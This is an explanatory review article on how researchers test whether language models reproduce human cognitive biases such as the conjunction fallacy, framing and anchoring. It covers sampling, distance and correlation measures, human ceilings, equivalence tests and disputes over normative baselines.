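# Measuring whether AI models reproduce human cognitive biases

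## What is compared: model answers, human answers and a norm

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is in a text. It can continue a story or answer a question by adding one word after another. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models, which run ChatGPT. Since about 2022, computer scientists and psychologists have been giving language models questions that people reliably get wrong, to see whether the models get them wrong in the same way. They compare the model's answers with people's answers and with the answer that a theory of rational judgment, such as probability theory, prescribes.

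A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated norm, in a predictable direction. For example, a person who nearly always underestimates distances has a bias, while one who guesses sometimes too long and sometimes too short is only inaccurate. The *norm*, or normative baseline, is the answer, pattern or distribution of answers that a theory of rational judgment prescribes for a task. The *human baseline* is how human participants answer the same task, usually reported as averages or percentages. Much of the modern study of biases goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose article *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) traced "systematic and predictable errors" to rules of thumb that usually work well. Three of their tasks recur in research on language models.

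### Three classic tasks

The first concerns a fictitious woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright; she studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), and breaking it in a direct comparison is called the conjunction fallacy. The rule does not specify how likely Linda is to be a bank teller. One person may say 2% and another 20%, and neither is mistaken unless they rate the combination as more probable. Tversky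 and Kahneman proposed that people answer by resemblance, and Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller.

That 85% is often quoted as the human result, but the same article contains several others. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman reworded the option as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of 75 students, 57% still rated the combination as likelier. When 60 students had to choose which statement to bet on for $10, 56% chose the combination. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, and who rated each statement on a scale, 36% rated the combination as likelier. A model that committed the fallacy half the time would therefore look less biased than people or more biased, depending on which group supplied the baseline.

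The disease problem tests whether people choose differently when the same options are described in different words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other gave a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this second group chose the certain programme.

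Both programmes save 200 people on average, and a reasonable person might prefer either. The norm is only that changing the wording without changing the facts should not change the preference. The 50-point drop between the two groups is the framing effect. No student saw both versions, so the bias can be detected only by comparing the groups, not from any one student's answer.

Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. In the demonstration that *Judgment under Uncertainty* made famous, experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants who got a 10 and 45 among those who got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap. The spin carries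 no information about the United Nations, so the norm is that the two groups should agree. A gap between their estimates is therefore enough to diagnose the bias, even if the true percentage is unknown.

The source of the number matters because it can be reasonable to move an estimate towards a figure from a trustworthy source. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) therefore presents the same numbers to models in two ways, as the output of a random generator and as information from a reliable source.

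In all three tasks the norm is a relation between answers, but in other tasks it is a single option. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), for example, includes scenarios about sticking with the status quo, where the normative response is to switch whenever the alternative has the higher expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Researchers sometimes disagree about which theory should supply the norm, and much of the argument has been about the Linda problem.

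Some well-known psychological findings disappear when other laboratories repeat the experiment, so the human side of the comparison needs checking too. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested 13 published effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten effects replicated consistently, including framing, tested with a lightly edited disease problem, and anchoring, tested with questions such as the height of Mount Everest. For at least these two, a model that shows no effect is failing to reproduce a real human bias.

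### How a model becomes a participant

A researcher gives a model the Linda problem as a *prompt*, the text the model has to continue, and records the continuation. One answer from one model to one prompt is a *draw*. A second draw may differ from the first because the program usually picks each word at random, favoring likelier words.

*Temperature* is the setting that controls how random this choice is. A word with probability p at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to p raised to the power 1/T at temperature T. Suppose a model has to answer with a single digit and, at temperature 1, gives "1" a probability of 0.8 and "2" a probability of 0.2. At temperature 0.5 these probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 they become about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so repeated draws give the same answer.

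The temperature setting determines what kind of result a study can have. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, used temperature 0 and scored each answer on whether it was correct and whether a person might plausibly have given it. At that setting, a model that favours the fallacy 51 to 49 gives the same output as one that favours it 99 to 1. The human figure is a share, 85% of a group. Getting a share from a model requires its *response distribution*, the share of each possible answer over many draws.

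In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, a study of choices between gambles, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave each prompt to 20 models ten times at temperature 1. They excluded answers without a valid choice when computing the share of answers for each option. Ten draws give a rough estimate, since a model that chooses an option half the time on average will choose it anywhere from two to eight times in about 98% of sets of ten. They also tried 50 draws and found that their results hardly changed, presumably because their conclusions rest on many prompts. More draws give a more precise estimate of how one model responds to one prompt, but they are not equivalent to a sample of different people.

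Researchers can sometimes use a model's answer probabilities instead of sampling its answers. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) used the probability that a model assigned to each permitted answer, which is equivalent to drawing infinitely many samples. In one experiment, they gave the model a record in which a Ms. Olson had judged whether a sentence was grammatical, with her verdict left blank. They simulated other participants by changing the name and title. Such a prompt elicits the model's prediction of what a person would answer, which may well differ from the answer the same model gives when asked the question directly.

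Models also differ in how much they write before they answer. A *reasoning model* is trained to write out intermediate steps first, and an ordinary model can do something similar if the prompt asks for a *chain of thought*, a written line of reasoning. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared models held to a single token (a word or piece of a word), models allowed a chain of thought of up to 500 tokens, and reasoning models. The task was to gather evidence and then draw a conclusion from it, and 50 people played a graphical version. With extended reasoning, models equalled or beat the people at drawing the conclusion, but not at deciding what evidence to gather. Any assessment of a model therefore has to state how the model was allowed to answer.

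### Two reasons for asking, with opposite hopes

Some researchers want to use models in place of human participants, because recruiting people is slow and costs money (Ge and colleagues paid their 360 participants an average of $24 an hour). A psychologist or economist could try out an experiment cheaply on a model that answered as people do. Such a model would need to show human biases to the same degree as people. If it gave the biased answer to the Linda problem on every draw, it would be a poor substitute for a group in which 15% did not. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) requires simulated choices to match human biases probabilistically and to respond to context as people's choices do.

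*Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for using such models in research, sets a stricter condition by requiring a simulated participant to reproduce human behaviour on the researcher's own experiment. Success on published experiments does not guarantee this, so the paper proposes collecting answers from at least some real people. In October 2026, *Cross-Centaur* (2026) still described the fidelity of simulated participants as an open empirical question.

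Other researchers are interested in models that advise people or make decisions for them. In these roles a human bias is a defect, and the model should follow the norm. For example, a patient who asks whether to have an operation should get the same recommendation whether the prompt mentions a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate.

Because people are partly rational, the same change can, up to a point, bring a model closer to both human answers and the norm. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) had people and models judge the expected payoffs of 121 games. Letting a non-reasoning model write out a chain of thought brought its answers closer to both the human judgments and the game-theoretic answers. However, GPT-5 fit game theory better than its predecessor, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but fit the human judgments less well.

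Aher and colleagues found an early case of the same conflict. They simulated people guessing obscure quantities, and most of the participants simulated with ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave the exact melting point of aluminium, 660 degrees Celsius. Older GPT models did not seem to have this flaw. They suspected that it came from the training that makes newer models more truthful, a quality people want in an adviser.

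A model can also match neither human answers nor the norm. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the choices of leading conversational models correlated below 0.5 with those of an ideal agent that always takes the higher expected payoff, and none of the leading models, conversational or reasoning, correlated above 0.42 with the human participants. Some models even show a *reversed bias*, an effect that runs against the human direction. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven recent models and found anchoring in the human direction in all of them, but reversed framing effects. The estimates are rough because there were only five items for each bias, though the framing result was statistically reliable. A reversed framing effect makes a model useless as a stand-in for human participants, and it is still a bias if the model is used as an adviser.

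### How the question arose

Researchers took up this question between 2021 and 2023, after OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could give sensible answers to questions in ordinary prose. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues showed that GPT-3's answers changed with the choice of examples in the prompt. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, noted that such results resembled human biases and used framing and anchoring to identify where a model might fail, mostly testing Codex, a GPT model for writing computer code. A few months later Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 classic psychological tasks, including the Linda problem, on which it chose the feminist bank teller. Aher and colleagues posted their work on simulated participants in August 2022, and by 2023 Argyle and colleagues were using models to predict how different groups of people would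 answer surveys.

One early argument was that models would be far more rational than people, because the text they learn from contains the laws of probability. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues instead that models copy the behaviour of the people described in that text, even where the text labels the behaviour as a bias. If so, the published literature on cognitive bias may be helping to make models biased.

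Much of the evidence concerns models that newer ones have since replaced, and the answers have changed. The survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) describes work in which GPT-3 made human-like intuitive errors that ChatGPT and GPT-4 largely avoided. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. GPT-5 now has successors too. Not every bias fades as models improve. The same paper cites two 2025 studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models, but also a 2026 study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models still anchored on a number when the prompt told them to ignore it.

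## When a bias counts as reproduced: definitions and measures

A claim that a model "shows the framing effect" can mean that its bias matches people's in direction only, or in size as well. In the disease problem, the share of people who chose the certain programme fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. If the share of a model's answers that choose it also falls by about 50 points, the model has reproduced the bias in both direction and size. If the share falls by 15 points, the model has a weaker bias than people, and if it falls by 80 points, a stronger one. If the share does not change, the bias is absent, and if it rises, the bias is reversed.

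A model can also make errors that people do not make, and that researchers working from a list of human biases would not think to test for. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, gave people and Llama-3.1-70B short stories about sports tournaments and asked how strong the athletes were and how hard they had tried. People adjusted their estimates moderately after a surprising result. In some stories, after a fast athlete lost once to a slower opponent, the model rated the athlete the same as or lower than that opponent.

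### The rational answer plus a correction

Behavioural economists often describe a human decision as the rational answer plus a correction. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, writes this as y = s + δ, where y is what a person does, s is what the theory prescribes and δ is the correction. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the second player rejects the offer. In theory the second player should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the money.

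A model's δ is its answer minus the prescribed one. The ratio of the model's δ to the human δ corresponds to the verdicts above. It is near 1 if the model reproduces the bias, between 0 and 1 if the model's bias is weaker, above 1 if it is stronger, 0 if it is absent, and negative if it is reversed. If the human δ is zero, the ratio is undefined, and any nonzero δ in the model is an error people do not make. In the disease problem, the theory prescribes a difference of zero between the two wordings, so δ equals the bias effect.

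Teo points out that asking only whether a model is human-like mixes up two failures. A model may miss the rational answer, or it may find the rational answer where people do not. More capability could fix the first failure but does not help with the second. Teo also makes the bolder claim that models have no δ in well-known games because they reproduce solutions from their training text. But Teo's survey of earlier studies contains a counterexample. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. The theory prescribes 0%, because each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The model's δ was therefore larger than the human one.

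The sum is therefore safer as a way of describing results than as a theory of how models work. It does not always fit human behavior either. Teo acknowledges that prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, treats bias as a distortion of the probabilities themselves instead of a term added at the end.

One experiment can support two different verdicts on whether a model reproduces a bias. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated nine published experiments on business decisions with 11 models. In one experiment, participants forecast the next day's demand from past figures. The measure, α, is the share of the latest forecasting error that a participant carries into the next forecast. It should be 0 in a stable market, where fluctuations are temporary, and 0.94 in an unstable one. In the stable market, α was 0.59 for people and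 0.16 for GPT-4. In the unstable market, it was 0.89 for people and 0.33 for GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore erred in the same direction as people in both markets, but its error was smaller than theirs in the stable market and much larger in the unstable one.

Both people and GPT-4 overreacted in the stable market and underreacted in the unstable one, so Zhang and colleagues counted the bias as replicated. But GPT-4's overreaction was just over a quarter of the human one (0.16 against 0.59), while its underreaction was about 12 times as large (0.61 against 0.05). GPT-4 reacted less than people in both markets, so it was closer to the norm in the stable market and further from it in the unstable one.

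When people follow the rational norm on a task, no measure can separate human-like answers from rational ones, because the two are the same. The people in Wong and colleagues' experiments came close to the judgments that probability theory prescribes, so a good match with them is weak evidence that a model shares human biases. Ge and colleagues chose gambles on which people depart from the norm. Their participants' choices correlated at only 0.14 with those of an ideal agent that maximises payoff. A model that chose exactly as the ideal agent does would have the same low correlation with people, which would clearly distinguish it from a human-like model.

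### Three invented models and the disease problem

Suppose researchers give both wordings of the disease problem to three hypothetical models, A, B and C. The human figures are from Tversky and Kahneman.

| | Chose the certain programme (lives saved) | Chose the certain programme (deaths) | Bias effect | Pooled average | Mean distance from people | Mean squared error | Mean Jensen-Shannon divergence |
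|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 22% | +50 points | 47% | – | – | – |
| Model A (invented) | 100% | 50% | +50 points | 75% | 28 points | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| Model B (invented) | 47% | 47% | 0 points | 47% | 25 points | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| Model C (invented) | 22% | 72% | −50 points | 47% | 50 points | 0.250 | 0.131 |

The *difference between conditions* is the share who choose the certain programme under the first wording minus the share who choose it under the second. By this measure, A reproduces the bias, B lacks it and C reverses it. Large benchmarks report such signed scores. Some researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation of the answers to get Cohen's d, which can be very large when a model's answers hardly vary. The difference doesn't measure the level of the answers. Under the first wording, A chose the certain programme every time, while 72% of people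 did.

The direction of a framing effect matters as much as its size. Ge and colleagues measure *frame consistency*, which is 1 minus the average gap between a model's choices under the two framings, regardless of the gap's direction. On a measure like this, people, A and C would all score 0.5 on the disease problem. Ge and colleagues found that framing affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1 considerably more than people, and hardly affected reasoning models such as GPT-5.1. These results show how sensitive the models are to framing, but not whether the conversational models have a stronger form of the human bias or a reversed one.

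Another approach is to measure how far the model's answers lie from people's in each condition and then average. The *mean distance* uses the plain gaps. The *mean squared error* squares them first, so that large gaps count for more:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is the model's share in condition i, hᵢ is the human share and n is the number of conditions. On both measures B, which has no framing effect, comes out closer to people than A, which has the human effect exactly. The reason becomes clear when the error for two conditions is split into two parts:

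MSE = (difference in pooled averages)² + (half the difference in bias effects)²

A's error is all in the first part (0.28² = 0.078), and B's is all in the second (0.25² = 0.063). Missing a 50-point bias altogether adds only as much error as being 25 points off in how often the model chooses the certain programme overall. The pooled average alone is an even worse measure, since B and C both match the human 47% exactly.

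*Correlation across items* shows whether the model's answers rise and fall with people's. The usual version, Pearson's r, is

r = Σ (mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ (hᵢ − h̄)²]

where m̄ and h̄ are the averages over all items. Ge and colleagues made this their main measure because they wanted to know whether choices shifted together across contexts, and they report that the mean squared error usually led to the same conclusions. With only two conditions it is useless: A gets +1, C gets −1, and B has no correlation because its answers do not vary.

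With more items, a correlation can be high for reasons unrelated to the bias. For example, in a large set of scenarios like the disease problem, the share of people choosing the certain option, averaged over both framings, might vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Framing might then move the share in each scenario up or down by 10 points, a bias effect of 20 points. A model that matched every scenario's average exactly but showed no framing effect would still correlate with people at 0.89. To test for the bias, researchers need to correlate the bias effects themselves or check them separately.

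A high correlation does not guarantee that the simulated answers are at the right level either. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 Baltimore-area residents and recorded its predictions for 22 new survey questions before anyone had answered them. The questions ranked in roughly the same order by average answer for simulated and real residents, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But 64% of the simulated residents reported opening their windows in the past 24 hours, compared with 37.5% of the real residents.

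### Comparing whole distributions

An average doesn't show how answers are spread. Suppose a model always answers 3 on a five-point scale, while half of the people answer 1 and half answer 5. Both averages are 3, but no person answered 3.

The *Wasserstein distance* is the least amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into the other, counting both how many answers have to move and how far. In this example every answer has to move two steps, so the distance is 2. For an ordered scale, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

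W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

where F(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the model. The measure needs an order. If the answers are unordered, such as names of political parties, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses the *total variation distance*, the smallest share of answers that would have to change category. With only two possible answers, both distances shrink to the plain gap between the shares, so A is 28 points from people under each wording.

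The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with a half-and-half mixture of the two. If P(k) is the share of people who gave answer k, Q(k) is the model's share, and M(k) is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(k) ln[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) ln[Q(k)/M(k)]

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no answer in common. Each half of its formula is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which some researchers use directly to compare people's answers with a model's. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that the Kullback-Leibler divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped, and that this could change the conclusion. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in either order.

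The divergence ignores how far apart the answers are, which is a weakness. If everyone answers 1, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 5 both score 0.69, although their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 4. But the divergence is sensitive to answers that a model never gives. Model A's choices differ from people's by 28 percentage points under both wordings, but its divergence is 0.108 under the first and 0.043 under the second. The first is higher because the model never chose the gamble under that wording, whereas 28% of people did.

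In Zhang and colleagues' nine experiments, all 11 models reproduced the direction of the forecasting bias and many reproduced most of the effects, but their answers were often distributed quite differently from people's. Measuring only the effects would miss this difference. For LLaMA 3.3 70B, the difference in spread made up more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance between its answers and people's in four experiments. In one inventory task, people's orders varied widely, while four of the strongest models ordered only a few different quantities.

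A finer comparison of distributions still does not detect the bias, because it treats each wording separately and ignores direction. B also scores better than A on the Wasserstein distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A researcher who wants a stand-in for human participants needs a model that shows a bias effect of the right size and sign, and whose responses are also a small distance from the human responses within each condition.

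### What an average of people hides

The human figure in these comparisons is usually an average over people who each answered once. If 47% chose the certain programme, it could be that 47 people in 100 firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the gamble, or that everyone wavers and picks it 47% of the time. Asking everyone twice would distinguish the two cases, because all of the firm group would repeat their answer but only about half of the wavering group would. A model that picks the certain programme on 47% of its draws resembles one person from the wavering group.

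The average bias effect is just as ambiguous. If everyone in the disease problem had a firm answer to each wording, a drop from 72% to 22% in the share choosing the sure option would mean that between 50 and 72 people in 100 switch to the gamble when they read about deaths, and that up to 22 might switch the other way. Tversky and Kahneman showed each student only one version, so their data cannot narrow these ranges.

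Individuals do seem to waver, at least on questions of fact. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people eight general knowledge questions and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, which would not happen if the second guess only added noise to a fixed opinion. Wong and colleagues let participants express doubt by giving five answers to every question. They then pooled all the answers, so the distribution mixes disagreement between people with uncertainty within each person.

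Averaging also cancels errors that differ from person to person, but leaves the errors that people share. A human average can therefore be much closer to the norm than most individuals are. At a livestock show in 1906, for example, visitors' guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* that pooling people's answers can make them look more rational than they are. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had earlier asked people to predict quantities such as their total time on hold, given that they had already waited three minutes. The study covered eight topics, with over 125 participants for each, and the median predictions were close to the best that probability theory allows. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people know the true distributions of quantities such as waiting times and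 lifespans, and reason from them correctly.

Mozer and colleagues simulated people who know far less, each remembering only two examples, such as two past waits. Each simulated person discards any example shorter than the current wait and predicts the shortest one left, or adds 30% to the current wait if none is left. For six of the eight topics, the medians of these simulated groups fitted the human medians better than the optimal predictions did. The human data also varied at least as much as the simulated data. The averages cannot rule out that people reason from two examples, though none of these results proves that they do. A language model that always gave the optimal prediction would match the human medians but resemble few of the individual people.

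Saying that a model has reproduced a bias describes only its answers. A model may match the whole distribution of human answers but reach them in a different way. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, caution against treating such a match as evidence of a shared process.

### The human ceiling

A Wasserstein distance of 0.07 could be a close match or a poor one. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* points out that a distance is large or small only in comparison with something else. The natural comparison is how well people match other people. Researchers randomly split the human sample into two halves many times and measure how closely the halves agree each time. The result is called the *human ceiling*.

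Bafna and colleagues split their 1,161 real respondents in half 1,000 times. The two halves ranked the 22 questions by average answer almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so the model's lower correlation of 0.71 reflects its own errors. When the questions were ranked by the difference between conservatives and liberals, the halves correlated at only 0.35, because the two groups hardly differed on these questions and the ranking was mostly noise. GPT-4.1 scored a poor 0.08 on this measure, but even another group of people could not be expected to reach 0.71.

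For the differences between full-time workers and the unemployed, Bafna and colleagues' model scored 0.57 against the full human sample, above the ceiling of 0.55 set by comparing two halves of the sample. The full sample is less noisy than a half, and against half-samples the model scored 0.51. Even against half-samples, a model can exceed the ceiling, because each half is a noisy estimate of what the population thinks. Comparing two halves includes the noise of both, while comparing one half with a model that had the population averages exactly right would include the noise of only that half.

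For this reason *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates a higher ceiling from the correlation r between the halves:

ceiling = √[2r / (1 + r)]

The Spearman-Brown correction, 2r / (1 + r), estimates how well two samples of the full size would agree. Its square root estimates how well a perfect, noiseless predictor would agree with the full sample. An r of 0.55 gives a ceiling of about 0.84. This ceiling is only a rough guide for Bafna and colleagues' data, because they used rank correlations, but it suggests that 0.57 left plenty of room for improvement.

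The ceiling depends on how many people took part. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of judgments about meaning, the average rating would need about 14 raters per item to reach a reliability of 0.90 when people saw the items out of context, and 25 to 29 when they saw them in context. Noise in the model's answers also lowers the ceiling. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* accounts for this by calculating the ceiling as the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. A model sampled ten times per item may therefore correlate poorly with people partly because ten samples are too few.

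For distances, the equivalent of a ceiling is a floor, the distance between one set of human data and another. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that two halves of one human sample had a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 on a questionnaire about belief in a just world and 0.03 on one about gut feelings. The average distances between models and people were 0.19 and 0.07. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) calculates its floor by drawing 100 new samples at random from the human answers and measuring how far each is from the original set. Zhang and colleagues compared human data from different laboratories that ran the same experiment. Their floor is easier for models to reach because it includes real differences between groups of participants as well as chance.

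Two samples from the same source nearly always lie some distance apart. Because a distance cannot be negative, these chance differences do not cancel out. If a model chooses each of two options half the time, two sets of ten draws from it will differ by 18 percentage points on average, and two sets of 100 draws by about 6. An unsigned measure such as frame consistency has the same problem, so it makes any model with few draws look more sensitive to framing than it is.

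Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UNPREDICTABENCH*, correct for it by shuffling. Their benchmark has 448 tasks in which a model should produce random values from a known distribution. They mix the model's values with the correct ones, divide the mixture at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measure the Wasserstein distance between the groups. They do this 999 times to learn what distances chance alone produces. The corrected score is

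z = (W − μ) / σ

where W is the distance they actually observed, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled distances. A true random number generator scored about −0.1, while GPT-5.4's average scores on different kinds of task ranged from 9 to 19. The generator's Jensen-Shannon divergence, which they did not correct in this way, was 0.02 and not zero. A large z shows that a mismatch is too big to be chance, but it also grows with the number of draws, so it does not replace the distance as a measure of size.

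### Showing that a bias is absent

In the table, model B chose the certain programme equally often under both wordings. Whether this shows that it has no framing effect depends on how many draws the percentages are based on. The usual significance test only checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no effect, and data from a small sample rarely would be. Abaskohi and colleagues ran such a test with different numbers of draws. The answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed as correctly random on 98% of the tasks with two draws per task, but on only 5% with 100 draws. With two draws, the test had too little data to detect the model's departures from correct randomness.

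To show that a bias is absent, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*, which usually consists of two one-sided tests. The researcher chooses in advance a margin, ε (epsilon), below which an effect would be too small to matter. One test is used to rule out effects of +ε or more, and the other to rule out effects of −ε or less. If both ranges are ruled out, the researcher can conclude that the effect lies between −ε and +ε. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the effect falls entirely between those limits.

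Suppose a model chose the certain programme in five of ten draws under each wording. The observed effect is zero, but the 90% interval runs from about −37 to +37 points, so the true effect could still be most of the size of the human one. To keep the interval within 5 points of zero, the researcher would need more than 540 draws of each wording, even if the two shares were identical.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applies both difference and equivalence tests to the same data. People rated pairs of texts on a five-point scale, where 3 meant the two were equally good. The average ratings were all within 0.06 of 3, and none differed significantly from it. Because this did not establish equal quality, the researchers also ran equivalence tests with a margin of 0.30, and all eight averages passed. *CoBRA* (2025) uses equivalence testing to study biases in simulated people. The test confirmed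 that Mistral-7B's bias was practically unchanged when it was told to act as an economist, which should have made it less biased.

The same logic applies to the claim that a model's bias is as large as people's. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends testing whether the difference between the two effects is smaller than a set margin, and gives 0.01 as a typical margin for answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For the disease problem that would be one percentage point, and the original human data are too imprecise for such a narrow margin. With 152 and 155 students in the two groups, the 50-point effect has a standard error of about 5 points. Even if a model's effect were exactly 50 points over an unlimited number of draws, the smallest difference the test could rule out would be about 8 points. Ruling out smaller differences would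 require more human participants.

Choosing the equivalence margin means judging how large an effect must be to matter, and the choice can determine the conclusion. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compares exam questions, uses a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. A margin of 0.1 would have required impractically large samples, and one of 0.3 risked declaring different things equivalent. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the results can make almost any small effect count as absent. Often neither the significance test nor the equivalence test succeeds, and then the data are compatible both with no bias and with one large enough to matter.

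## Where the norm comes from and when it is disputed

A bias is a departure from a norm, so an answer that is biased under one norm can be sensible under another. Researchers take their norms from probability theory, logic, economics and statistics. Some of these norms determine the answer to a question, while others determine only how several answers should relate to one another.

### A correct number, or only a correct relation

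In the cab problem, which Tversky and Kahneman analysed in 1982, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. Of the city's cabs, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court finds that this witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Bayes' rule, which prescribes how evidence should change a probability, gives a single correct number:

P(Blue | witness says Blue) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) ≈ 0.41

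Someone who answers 80% has ignored how rare Blue cabs are. But the 41% answer is correct only if the witness makes errors at the same rates on the street as in the court's test. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (1996) prefers an analysis by Birnbaum based on how eyewitnesses behave. Suppose the court tested the witness with equal numbers of each colour, but on the street the witness expects mostly Green cabs and says "Blue" only on strong evidence, to make as few mistakes as possible. In a standard model of such decisions, a witness with the same eyesight would then recognise about 43% of Blue cabs and mistake about 3% of Green ones for Blue. The probability that the cab was Blue would rise to about 71%.

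It takes at least two answers to violate a norm of coherence, such as the conjunction rule. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, recall a violation of the rule that involves no personality sketch. People estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text have *n* as their second-last letter, and later how many end in *-ing*. The median estimate was nearly three times as high for *-ing*, although every word with that ending also has *n* as its second-last letter.

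Invariance, the norm behind the disease problem, also concerns how answers relate to each other, but these answers are preferences instead of probabilities. A researcher can therefore score whether a set of answers is consistent even when the task has no correct answer. For example, people often choose gamble A over gamble B but then put a higher price on B. Neither response is wrong by itself, but the two are hard to reconcile. Many causal questions also have no fixed answer, so researchers can score only whether the answers are consistent.

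### The same choice under two norms

Suppose someone must choose between a certain $400 and a 50% chance of $1,000. The gamble pays $500 on average, so a person who wants the highest expected payoff makes an error by taking the $400.

Expected utility theory averages how much each outcome is worth to the person, called its utility, instead of the amount of money. If utility is the square root of the gain, the sure $400 is worth √400 = 20 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × √1,000 ≈ 15.8, so taking the $400 is now the rational choice. This person should prefer any sure sum above $250 to the gamble, while a payoff maximiser should prefer only sums above $500, so the two norms lead to opposite choices for any sum in between.

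The answer can change again, because economists often apply utility to a person's total wealth and not just to the gain. Someone with square-root utility who already owns $225 would be indifferent. The sure option gives √625 = 25, and the gamble gives the average of √225 = 15 and √1,225 = 35, which is also 25. Anyone richer with the same utility function should gamble. Calling the cautious choice rational therefore assumes that the person considers only the gain, owns less than $225, or dislikes risk more than the square root implies.

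Ge and colleagues' ideal agent always takes the higher expected payoff, so any cautious choice that gives up expected payoff counts as a departure from the norm. Some choices are errors under any utility function in which more money is better. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of students who bet that Linda was a feminist bank teller. A bet that she was a bank teller would have won whenever theirs did, and in other cases too.

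### When the norm is a distribution

When a model is asked to simulate one flip of a fair coin, either "heads" or "tails" is acceptable. The norm applies to many flips, about half of which should be heads. If the flips form a sequence, each result should also match the previous one about half the time. A model that writes heads, tails, heads, tails has the right share of heads but never repeats a result.

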